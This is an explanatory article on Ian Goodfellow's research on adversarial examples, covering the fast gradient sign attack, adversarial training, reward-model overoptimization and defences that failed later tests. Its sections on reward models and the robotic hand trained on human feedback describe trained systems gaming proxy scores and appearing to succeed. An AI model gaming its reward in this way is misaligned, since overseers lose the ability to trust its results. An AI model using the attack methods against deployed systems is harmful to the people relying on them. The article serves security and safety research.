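# Ian Goodfellow on adversarial examples and machine learning security as a safety problem

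## What adversarial examples are and why Goodfellow called them a safety problem

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. In the standard illustration, researchers at Google changed the colour values in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier that had labelled the original "panda" labelled the altered copy "gibbon". Spam filters and game-playing programs have the same weakness. Ian Goodfellow, the American computer scientist who coined the term, argued from the mid-2010s that these inputs belong to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from behaving in harmful ways their designers didn't intend. He also argued that researchers could start on the problem immediately, using existing systems.

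Goodfellow started at Google as an intern in 2013 and left its research group Google Brain in March 2016. He spent a year at OpenAI and two more at Google, then moved to Apple in March 2019 and joined DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, in 2022, according to 9to5Google's *Apple ML exec that left over in-person work policy joining Alphabet’s DeepMind* (2022). In *Spotlight on our Alumni*, an interview with Mila, the Montreal institute that grew out of his old university laboratory, he said he had led Google Brain's "red team" on adversarial machine learning and that his work at DeepMind involved fusion power and the factual accuracy of language models. Wikipedia's *Ian Goodfellow* says he left Google in 2025, without citing a source, and lists him as co-founder of a startup as of July 2026, citing his LinkedIn profile. Most of his public statements about adversarial examples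 date from 2014 to 2019 and reflect his views at that time.

### The definition

Usage of the term "adversarial examples" shifted in its first few years, and Goodfellow tried to settle its meaning in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a keynote lecture at a security workshop. He defined adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". He admitted that the field had no agreed definition, but thought that coining the term gave him some right to promote one.

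On this definition, the change need not be small. In the early papers, researchers altered real images imperceptibly, and many readers came to see the invisible change as essential. Goodfellow's counterexample was a photo he took on his phone of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". The photo was unaltered, but he counted it as an adversarial example because he had gone looking for a strange setting that would fool the model.

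He also judged mistakes against correct behaviour rather than human perception. In object recognition, human labels may be the best stand-in for the truth, but people fall for optical illusions, and Goodfellow wanted models that are harder to fool than a person. The distinction matters more outside vision. For example, whether code is malicious depends on what it does, regardless of how it looks to a human reader.

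Finally, an input still counts as an adversarial example if it fails to fool the model. If only successful attacks counted, every model would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples by definition, and nobody could compare defences.

The definition of adversarial examples covers only inputs to a finished model. Corrupting the training data (poisoning) and copying a model by sending it queries (model theft) are separate attacks. The definition also doesn't specify a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what counts as success. A claim that a model is robust means little without one. In 2018 Goodfellow advised writing the threat model as a game, with permitted moves and an objective for each side. The two objectives need not be exact opposites. For example, an intruder at a door with face recognition gains nothing if the system identifies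 them as some other stranger, because they need to be identified as someone with access. In a "white box" game the attacker has full access to the model, while "black box" means limited access or none, and Goodfellow pointed out that papers used the second label for very different amounts of access.

Goodfellow did not claim the discovery for himself. Battista Biggio and colleagues published attacks of this kind on neural networks in 2013, and a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, including Goodfellow, followed late that year. Goodfellow treated the two as concurrent because he had an e-mail from 2012 that mentioned Szegedy's work. He also cited a 2004 paper by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues as earlier work on securing convex models, which are simpler models whose training can't get stuck in a solution that falls short of the best one. He considered securing them very different from securing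 neural networks. He thought deep learning researchers took notice only in 2013 because image recognition had just begun to match people on some benchmarks, and before then mistakes were so common that almost nobody was interested in another way to cause them.

### The 2014 paper

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had found their earlier examples with a computationally intensive optimisation routine, but the cause was unknown. Researchers usually guessed the opposite, that deep networks were so nonlinear that the boundary between "panda" and "gibbon" might be irregular enough to leave small pockets of error close to every image.

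Their attack follows from that idea. Training a network relies on a cost, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the right label. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to bring the cost down. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and asks how the cost would change if the image changed. The answer is a gradient: a list with one number for each colour value in the image, giving how fast the cost rises as that value rises. The attacker then discards the sizes of those numbers and keeps only their signs:

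x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the loss, ∇ₓ J its gradient with respect to x, and ε the step size, which the attacker chooses. The attacker raises each colour value with a positive gradient by ε and lowers each one with a negative gradient by ε, producing the altered image x̃. Goodfellow and his co-authors named this the fast gradient sign method because the attacker needs to compute the gradient only once.

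For the panda, ε was 0.007. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an early article for a general technical audience, Goodfellow reported that the classifier was 60% confident in "panda" before the change and 99% confident in "gibbon" after it. He also noted that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture, the form in which ordinary image files store colour. The attack altered the more precise numbers inside the program, so saving the picture as a normal file would have erased the change.

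Tiny changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a model's output. A purely linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, all the changes push the score up. With n input values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers of that period, has 150,528 values. If ε is 0.007 and the average weight size is 0.01, each value adds only 0.00007 to the score on average, but together they add about 10.5. In logistic regression, a simple two-class model, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so a shift of 10.5 multiplies the odds of the wrong class by about 36,000.

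Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 0.007, the effects mostly cancel, and the score in this example typically moves by about 0.03. An adversarial change does damage because the attacker uses the gradient to choose the direction for each value, so the effects add up.

Deep networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers deliberately build them out of nearly linear parts to make them easier to train, and that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore work on them too. They tested the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The models included maxout networks, a kind of deep network, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored reference point.

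| Model | Images | ε | Error on attacked images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so these changes to the digits are clearly visible. Goodfellow and his co-authors defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. The most informative result is in the last row, where the strongly nonlinear model, an RBF network, was still wrong about half the time but had almost no confidence in its wrong answers. However, RBF networks also generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow's team tried were hard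 to train.

They also tested rival explanations, including the idea that the errors come from quirks of individual networks. If so, averaging several networks should remove them, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool the whole ensemble. Under the linear account, an input made for one model often fools another because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a maxout network and an RBF network. An attacker can therefore train their own model, make inputs that fool it, and use them against a system whose internals they have never seen.

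All this is good evidence that near-linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, but weaker evidence that it is their only cause. Goodfellow and his co-authors conceded that their hypothesis did not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes.

The paper's other contribution was a practical defence. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but making them was too slow for extensive experiments. With the fast method, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new ones against the current version of the network at every step of training, and give the clean and altered images equal weight in the loss function. This method, called adversarial training, cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference (86.2% and 90.4% in two versions), as the arithmetic above would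 suggest. Adversarial training also lowered the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors in a test set of 10,000.

The fall in the error rate to 17.9% overstates how secure the trained network was. When it misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. It was also tested against the same low-computation attack used in training, and by 2018 Goodfellow was reporting that attacks using more computation could break it.

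### The 2017 claim

Goodfellow did not first study adversarial examples for the sake of safety, in the sense of making AI systems do what their designers intend. In 2014 he and his co-authors compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village because they were convincing on natural data but a sham elsewhere. They worried that the models had not learned the concepts behind the labels. In the early article, Goodfellow gave two practical reasons for studying the problem: training against adversarial examples could improve accuracy on ordinary data, and some systems, such as spam filters, have real adversaries.

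Goodfellow made the safety claim in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, published on 24 February 2017, days before he went back to Google. He wrote it with Nicolas Papernot, Sandy Huang, Yan Duan, Pieter Abbeel and Jack Clark. They called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term and that was hard enough to need a serious research effort.

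Their main reason was that simple systems such as image classifiers already behaved in ways their designers did not intend. They wrote that people who think about AI safety usually ask how to make learning agents far more intelligent than humans behave as intended. Nobody had such an agent to experiment on in 2017, but image classifiers were widely available.

The six authors also had evidence that adversarial examples worked outside the computer, which the panda alone could not show. Researchers had printed altered images on ordinary paper and photographed them with a phone, and the classifier still mislabelled a picture of a washer as a safe. The six suggested that an attacker might similarly use stickers or paint to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. This was speculation when they wrote it, but by June 2018 Goodfellow could include in his lecture a photograph of a stop sign doctored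 by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues.

Game-playing agents mattered to the argument because they take actions, whereas a classifier only labels its input. Small changes to the image of the game, some too subtle for a person to notice, made an agent playing Pong move its paddle down when it should have gone up, and made it harder for another agent to spot enemies in the game Seaquest. Agents trained with three widely used algorithms were all vulnerable. Five of the six authors were reporting their own work, as the list of papers in ML Anthology's *Goodfellow, Ian J* confirms. They also cited a study from the University of Nevada at Reno that found similar weaknesses.

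The six authors explained why adversarial examples are hard to defend against. Finding one means solving an optimisation problem for which mathematicians have no good general theory, so a defender can rarely prove that a defence rules out a whole class of attacks. A secure model also has to give good outputs on every possible input, whereas ordinary models work well only on the tiny fraction they are likely to receive. Each defence the six had tested blocked one kind of attack but left another open to an attacker who knew about the defence.

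Adversarial examples can be both "hard to fix" and "addressable in the short term" if addressing a problem means starting work on it. In 2017 a researcher could attack a model, count its errors, change the training and count again, but nobody could do that with a superhuman agent. If "addressable in the short term" is read as a forecast of a quick solution, it was too optimistic, because Goodfellow was still calling the topic unsolved sixteen months later.

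A sceptic would question the step from classifiers to safety. Someone had to alter the panda image to make the classifier label it a gibbon, and Goodfellow himself had written that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally. But the agents that worry safety researchers are expected to go wrong without an attacker. The six linked the two cases by observing that even simple algorithms can behave very differently from what their designers intend. The same is true of any software bug, so this does not show that work on one failure will help with the other. Goodfellow had a more specific link that requires no attacker, because an ordinary program searching for the inputs that a model scores highest carries out the same search an attacker would.

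## Why searching for a model's favourite input finds its mistakes

Goodfellow (2016) described a design tool he called a "universal engineering machine" in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, the slides for a guest lecture at Berkeley. Engineers train a model on past designs to predict how well a new one would perform. A computer then searches for the input with the highest predicted performance, and that input is the new design. This is called model-based optimization. Engineers often call the model a surrogate because it stands in for an experiment that costs too much to run on every candidate.

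Goodfellow explained the idea with a car in a 2017 lecture to Stanford's CS231n course, according to Chadha's notes on the lecture, *What are adversarial examples?* (2020). A network learns to predict from a car's blueprint whether the car will be fast. Someone then adjusts the blueprint, without changing the network, until the predicted speed is as high as possible. According to the notes, this currently gives unwanted results of the same kind as adversarial examples. If researchers solved that problem, the same procedure could produce the fastest car, the best graphics chip, the best chair and new drugs.

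On his closing slide at Berkeley, Goodfellow called inputs from outside the training domain a bottleneck for model-based optimization in general. A failed blueprint isn't strictly an adversarial example under the definition he promoted in 2018, because the engineer wanted a fast car, not a mistake. But the design tool can follow the gradient of the predicted speed, just as an attacker follows the gradient of the model's error.

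### The premises

The Berkeley slide has a diagram labelled "training data" and "extrapolation" and one sentence of text. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A learned model is accurate mainly near its training data.
2. Search moves away from that data.
3. Search tends to select inputs whose predicted scores are too high.
4. So the winning input is often an error.

Researchers normally test a model on examples from the same source as its training data, so a good test score is evidence only of how the model performs on data from that source. Goodfellow, who thought deep networks were too linear, warned in his early article that linear models become "excessively confident" when they extrapolate far from the training data. This is only a tendency, because a linear model is still right at that distance if the true relationship continues in a straight line.

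How far a search moves from the training data depends on the method. Gradient ascent can change every number in a blueprint at once, and most combinations of numbers do not describe a working car, so a few steps may leave the range of real designs. A program that only ranks a fixed list of candidates may stay within that range. But the best designs are often missing from the data, since engineers who already had many near-optimal cars would have little need for a program that invents new ones. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, identifies this mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error.

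Even a search that stays among familiar inputs picks out overestimates. Each prediction is the true value plus an error, and the top-ranked candidate usually ranks first partly because of an error in its favour. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call the resulting overestimate a "selection tax". If the errors average zero, have a typical size of σ and have no heavy tails, the predicted score of the best-scoring of N candidates exceeds its true value by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. Ma and Zhao prove that growth of this order does occur. The upper limit is about 4.3σ for 100 candidates and 7.4σ for a million.

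Selecting the candidate a model rates highest also makes its rare errors more likely to affect the result. Suppose the model badly overrates one candidate in 1,000. An engineer who checks 100 candidates at random has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. But a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated candidate, and if the overestimate is large enough, that candidate will be selected.

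This shows that the winner is worse than predicted, but not that it is bad. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the simplest case, in which the predicted score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, and X and Z are both normally distributed. Each extra point of predicted score then raises the expected true score by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is half a point if the variances are equal. Searching harder still helps the engineer, but by less than the model predicts.

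Selection alone is enough to predict that the chosen input's true score will be lower than its predicted score. For the true score to fall as the search continues, the errors have to get worse, for example by growing as the search moves away from the training data. The premises about training data give one reason they might. High average accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of failure. A common measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for. Ma and Zhao prove that a model with an R² arbitrarily close to 1 can still rank the worst candidate first, and that a very inaccurate model can rank the best one first.

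### A constructed example

Suppose a linear model predicts a car's speed from 10,100 numbers in its blueprint. A hundred of them affect speed, and the model gives each its correct weight, 0.1. The other 10,000 have no effect, but the model mistakenly gives each a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If a program moves every number by an amount e in whichever direction raises the prediction, the useful numbers add 100 × 0.1 × e = 10e to the predicted speed, and the irrelevant ones add 10,000 × 0.01 × e = 100e. The predicted speed rises by 110e but the true speed rises by only 10e, so about 91% of the predicted improvement is not real.

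An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. Suppose the numbers vary independently across past cars, with a standard deviation of 1 for each useful number and 0.1 for each irrelevant one. The true score then has a variance of 100 × 0.1² × 1² = 1, and the error has a variance of 10,000 × 0.01² × 0.1² = 0.01, so the model accounts for 99% of the variation in its test data. The mistaken weights matter only once the search moves the irrelevant numbers as far as the useful ones.

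The size of the damage depends on how the program changes the input and whether the irrelevant changes lower the true score. If the program follows the plain gradient, it moves each number in proportion to its weight, and half of the predicted gain is real. In the original version, the true score still rises because the irrelevant changes don't lower it. If each unit of irrelevant change instead lowered the true score by 0.002, perhaps because odd shapes add drag, those changes would lower it by 20e in total. The true score would then fall by 10e overall, while the predicted score would still rise by 110e.

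It is debatable whether weights like these are mistakes. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples are features, not bugs. They said the patterns an attacker exploits do help to predict the label, even though people don't notice them and a small change can reverse them. In their best-known experiment, they altered images to fool one network into choosing a particular wrong class, then relabelled each image with that class. To people, these images looked mislabelled. A second network trained only on them still classified ordinary images well above chance, so the alterations must have carried information about the classes.

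This is a serious alternative to the view that networks are simply wrong about such inputs, but it weakens the argument about design less. A pattern can predict performance in past designs without causing it. Gao and colleagues give an example in which informative answers tend to be long. A model can then learn to score answers by length and do well on its training data, but a search for high-scoring answers can make them longer without making them more informative. In the car example, the small weights might reflect the paintwork of racing teams, which would predict the speed of existing cars well, but a program that changed a car's paint would not make it faster.

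If Ilyas and colleagues are right, more data of the same kind won't remove the pattern, because it is really there. Engineers would need examples in which the pattern doesn't predict performance, and the surest way to get them is to build and test some of the designs that the search produces.

### Designs that fool the surrogate

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, explicitly treated bad designs as adversarial inputs. They studied the offline version of the problem, in which the engineer has a fixed set of past experiments and cannot run new ones during the search. Their method starts from designs in the data and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the network's prediction, to find the kind of designs that overestimates would lead a search to. Training then fits the network to the real measurements while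 lowering its predictions for these new designs and raising its predictions for designs in the data.

Trabucco and colleagues compare this to Goodfellow's adversarial training, but there the trainer knows the right label, because a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. Nobody knows the true performance of an altered blueprint, and a small change may ruin it. The conservative method therefore only discourages high predictions for these designs and doesn't try to learn their true performance.

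They tested the method on seven benchmark tasks, alongside plain gradient ascent on an ordinary network. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true value of the best one, averaged over eight trials. The results for plain gradient ascent are mixed:

| Task | How the benchmark computes the "true" score | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot shape | Exactly | 0.565 | 0.293 |
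| D'Kitty robot shape | Exactly | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Hopper robot controller | Exactly | 1.0 | 1.035 |
| DNA binding | Exactly | 0.439 | 0.977 |
| Fluorescent protein | With a learned model | 0.789 | 0.864 |
| DNA for protein production | With a learned model | 0.593 | 0.695 |
| Superconductor | With a learned model | 0.399 | 0.518 |

As Goodfellow's argument predicts, the search on the Ant task returned designs about half as good as one already in the data. But it beat the best known design on five of the seven tasks, although its lead on Hopper was tiny compared with the variation between trials. "The winner is often an error" is therefore too strong as a forecast for every problem. The scoring is generous, though, because one good design in 128 is enough even if the other 127 are bad, and in three of the successes the scores came from a learned model. The DNA-binding task uses sequences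 of eight letters, so there are only 65,536 possible designs and a search has little room to move away from known ones. Across all seven tasks, the conservative method averaged 0.985 on a normalised scale, against 0.750 for plain gradient ascent.

Ma and Zhao tested how well a surrogate's ordinary accuracy predicts the quality of the candidate it picks. They fitted 432 surrogates under six sets of conditions, using three design tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate, including 15,625 neural network architectures. In the worst case, the rank correlation between a surrogate's R² and the value lost by trusting its choice was only 0.33. They also tried a test that imitates real use, in which the surrogate picks a candidate from a pool and the engineer measures both that candidate and a fresh one to see which is better. This test's correlations were much higher, at 0.89 to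 0.99.

They also cite an autonomous materials science laboratory that, guided by a model's rankings of millions of candidate crystals, reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most were misidentified or already known. This case supports Goodfellow's argument less directly, because misidentifying a compound is a different error from overestimating its stability.

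### Answers that fool the reward model

Language models give a closer look at what happens as a search goes on. To train a chatbot, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted scores. The reward model is the surrogate and the answer is the design. (Goodfellow himself applied the argument to reward-maximizing agents.)

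Gao and colleagues could not afford to have people grade every answer, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and optimised against these "proxies" in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method had moved the distribution of answers from the original with a standard quantity, the KL divergence, and wrote d for its square root. The true score R then followed these curves:

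Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects the early gain and β the losses that build up with distance. In best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it continued to hold for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. The true score cannot fall under the simple noise model above, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training data. This is an interpretation, but it is the one we would expect from Goodfellow's premises.

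Training a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its outputs, can exploit a model's mistakes much as editing one input can, although an attacker needs only a single bad picture and a training run has to raise the average score over many prompts. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n for the same effect, and reached a higher peak in the true score. But when they plotted the true score against the proxy score, the two methods looked similar. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) attacks a reward model by training a policy, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that the target model scores highly and another reward model scores low. The search finds answers that are unlike the normal ones but still get high scores from the target.

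More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest true score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) fitted these peak scores with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the evidence that improvement is slow is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

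In their theory, the upper bound on the gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 4.6. Doubling the bound reached with a thousand comparisons would take roughly a trillion. Even then, the developer would have to know when to stop optimising. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the true score, which a developer who has only the proxy cannot do.

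### Staying close and checking the winner

The best practical objection to this argument is that engineers can restrict the search. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes a program that rejects a proposed wing if its distance from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data exceeds a fixed threshold. Developers of language models often penalise KL divergence for the same purpose. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence, though they suspected that other settings might change this.

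Staying close to familiar designs also gives up part of what Goodfellow hoped for, because it excludes some of the best designs. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still describes the data's poor coverage of high-value designs as the key difficulty. Some researchers now train a generative model to produce promising designs directly instead of searching over a scoring model, but the generative model learns from the same limited data.

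Engineers can measure the designs that the search has just found and retrain the surrogate on the results, which adds data where the problem arises. For reward models, Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh feedback in each, raises the final true score by β × d × log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant between rounds. Fresh feedback does not reduce the losses from plain noise.

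Ma and Zhao propose a stricter rule, in which any design can be proposed using the surrogate but only real measurements count as results. A bad surrogate can then lead to wasted experiments, but not to a bad design being accepted as good. In their tests, screening candidates with a surrogate that had passed their audit cut the number of real evaluations by a factor of 25, or 14 when training and auditing were counted in full and spread over a campaign of 100 designs.

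This is a more modest machine than the one on Goodfellow's slide, because someone still has to build the car, but it works with today's imperfect models. It also needs a final test that the search can't fool, such as timing the car with a stopwatch. For a chatbot's answers, the final test is usually human judgement, and people can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

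## What security can guarantee, and how his view changed

An engineer can test a proposed design before building it, but a spam filter or face recognition system usually acts on each prediction immediately. Its operators therefore want some assurance beforehand that the model will be right. They usually rely on its accuracy on a test set, which Goodfellow considered poor evidence of security.

A test score indicates a model's accuracy only on inputs that come from the same source as the test data and are independent of each other. In his 2018 keynote lecture, Goodfellow pointed out that attackers violate both conditions. They can send unusual inputs, such as the doctored stop sign, and once they find an input that fools the model, they can send it every time. A model that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can therefore be wrong on everything an attacker sends.

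### The norm-ball game

Most research on adversarial examples dealt only with a narrow class of unusual inputs. Goodfellow was partly responsible, because the 2014 paper had set up a simple game that other researchers adopted. In this game, a program draws a labelled image from the test set, the attacker alters it within a fixed distance of the original, and the defender's model classifies the result. The set of all images within that distance is called the "norm ball", because a norm is a way of measuring distance.

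The limit on how much an image could be altered was meant to solve a labelling problem. Researchers can't count errors without knowing the right answer for each altered image, and paying people to label them all is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the altered image can keep the original's label. Goodfellow wanted the limit to be as large as possible without letting alterations change the right answer, so that the game would cover more inputs.

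This is also why he preferred to measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm) rather than by the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm). In his example, random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left a handwritten 4 readable but moved it an L2 distance of 4.8. But one 4 and one 9 in the dataset were only 2.83 apart, so an L2 limit that allowed the noise would also let an attacker turn one digit into another. The noise has an L∞ size of 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart by the same measure.

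By 2018 he was calling the game a toy, useful for basic research because it was clear and difficult, but "not a current, applied security problem". He had hoped some simple idea would win the game and also work on inputs that nobody could label automatically. Instead, the best defences came from training directly on the game's score, and they didn't work outside the norm ball. A digit classifier by Aleksander Madry and colleagues withstood months of public attacks within its L∞ limit, but failed when attackers measured distance in another way. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no error exists within the limit, have the same weakness because each proof covers one kind of norm ball.

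In *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (2019), the slides for a talk at a safety workshop, Goodfellow recalled that he had expected the game itself to be only moderately difficult to win. More than 2,000 papers later, it was "still not really solved". Except on handwritten digits, even the defences that worked tended to reach only about 50% accuracy.

### Defences that failed later tests

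Some of the defences that looked better than this were Goodfellow's own, including thermometer encoding, which he presented in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2017). It follows from his view that networks are too linear. Training is easiest when a change to a weight has a large, predictable effect, but a secure network needs changes to the input to have small or unpredictable effects. He and his co-authors therefore changed the form of the input and not the trainable layers. Each colour value becomes a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour often leaves the row unchanged.

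Another, adversarial logit pairing, trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its altered copy. Goodfellow developed it with Harini Kannan and Alexey Kurakin, and his June 2018 lecture described it as the state of the art. Both defences did far worse when other researchers tested them:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
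| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet | 27.9% | 0.6% |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested thermometer encoding in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. The original attack failed for this reason, which made the network look secure even though its mistakes were still there. Researchers call this gradient masking. Combining the encoding with adversarial training gave worse results than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy in the same study. Goodfellow had noted in his slides that the encoding helped only a little against examples made for other models, which was a clue because those examples don't depend on the defended network's gradient. Athalye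 and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the network that Goodfellow's team had released. They lowered the network's accuracy significantly just by running the team's own attack for longer. The team acknowledged the result but said that its published figures came from different, unreleased models. The test therefore doesn't show whether those figures were right, but outsiders had no way to check them.

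Goodfellow also had hopes for indirect methods, which don't train on any particular attack. He thought these were the most likely to work outside the norm ball. One of them, logit squeezing, penalises a network for producing large scores. Four months after his lecture, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that logit squeezing and the non-adversarial form of logit pairing only made the attacker's search harder. They thought adversarial logit pairing might give some real protection, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

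Ensemble adversarial training has a better record, partly because Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, including Goodfellow, claimed less for it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that adversarial training with a fast attack can itself cause gradient masking, because a network can lower its training loss by weakening the fast attack instead of learning to resist strong ones. One such network misclassified 26.6% of images under the attack used in training and 64.8% under a slight variation of it. The remedy was to train partly on adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks, because the network in training can't influence those examples.

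Their best model came first out of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with a score of 95.3%. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow (2017) called the method the best defence so far on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that it failed against some attackers with full access to the model, and they had not tested attackers who send the model many queries. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested an attack of that kind in *GenAttack*. It produced the wrong label they had chosen for 95 of 100 images, compared with all 100 on an undefended network. The defence roughly doubled the median number of queries, from about 11,000 to 22,000.

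### Which attackers are realistic

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and two colleagues questioned whether any of this research concerned security. They found the standard norm-ball rules in well over fifty papers, but could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker must make an undetectable change to an image that someone else has picked. In their examples, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A person illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, since viewers will put up with it. Malware authors can rewrite their whole program as long as it still works.

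They attacked the digit classifier by Madry and colleagues with large, obvious changes to the background of each image, to show how little the standard rules cover. The digits stayed readable, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero.

They also proposed a simpler check, the "test set attack", in which the attacker tries ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many published defences make this attack easier because they increase the error rate on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a model that makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack.

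Goodfellow disagreed with this in a subsection under his own name. He argued that the volume that errors occupy is usually irrelevant, and that for security it matters more whether mistakes are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by other models. The fast gradient sign method picks out a single altered copy of each image. Together these copies take up no volume, yet most undefended models get them wrong.

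He also argued for choosing a model based on the share of inputs, p, expected to come from attackers. Overall accuracy is then (1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + p × accuracy under attack. On the published figures, adversarial logit pairing had higher overall accuracy than an undefended network when p exceeded 7.1%. The method is sensible, but the 7.1% threshold depended on a reported accuracy that Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye failed to reproduce the same month. Goodfellow had warned in his lecture that a smarter attack could lower such figures.

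In a footnote he defended research on small changes as basic science that might later help security. But he accepted the main criticism, and in 2019 he urged researchers to look beyond the norm ball. A panel at the workshop where he spoke also recommended more work on realistic threat models, according to Krakovna's (2019) *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*.

### The case for dynamic defences

Goodfellow's 2019 argument starts from the test set attack. In the standard game, the attacker gets a random starting image, so the game takes the worst case over small changes but only an average over starting images. He called this "expectimax". A real attacker can often choose the starting image too.

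Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs. An attacker who tries 100 of them should expect one error, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the attacker then keeps sending that input, the model's accuracy over the whole attack falls towards zero. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked through a longer example with a 2% error rate and 10,000 attempts. Finding a mistake takes 50 tries on average, and repeating it for the remaining attempts brings the total error rate to 99.51%.

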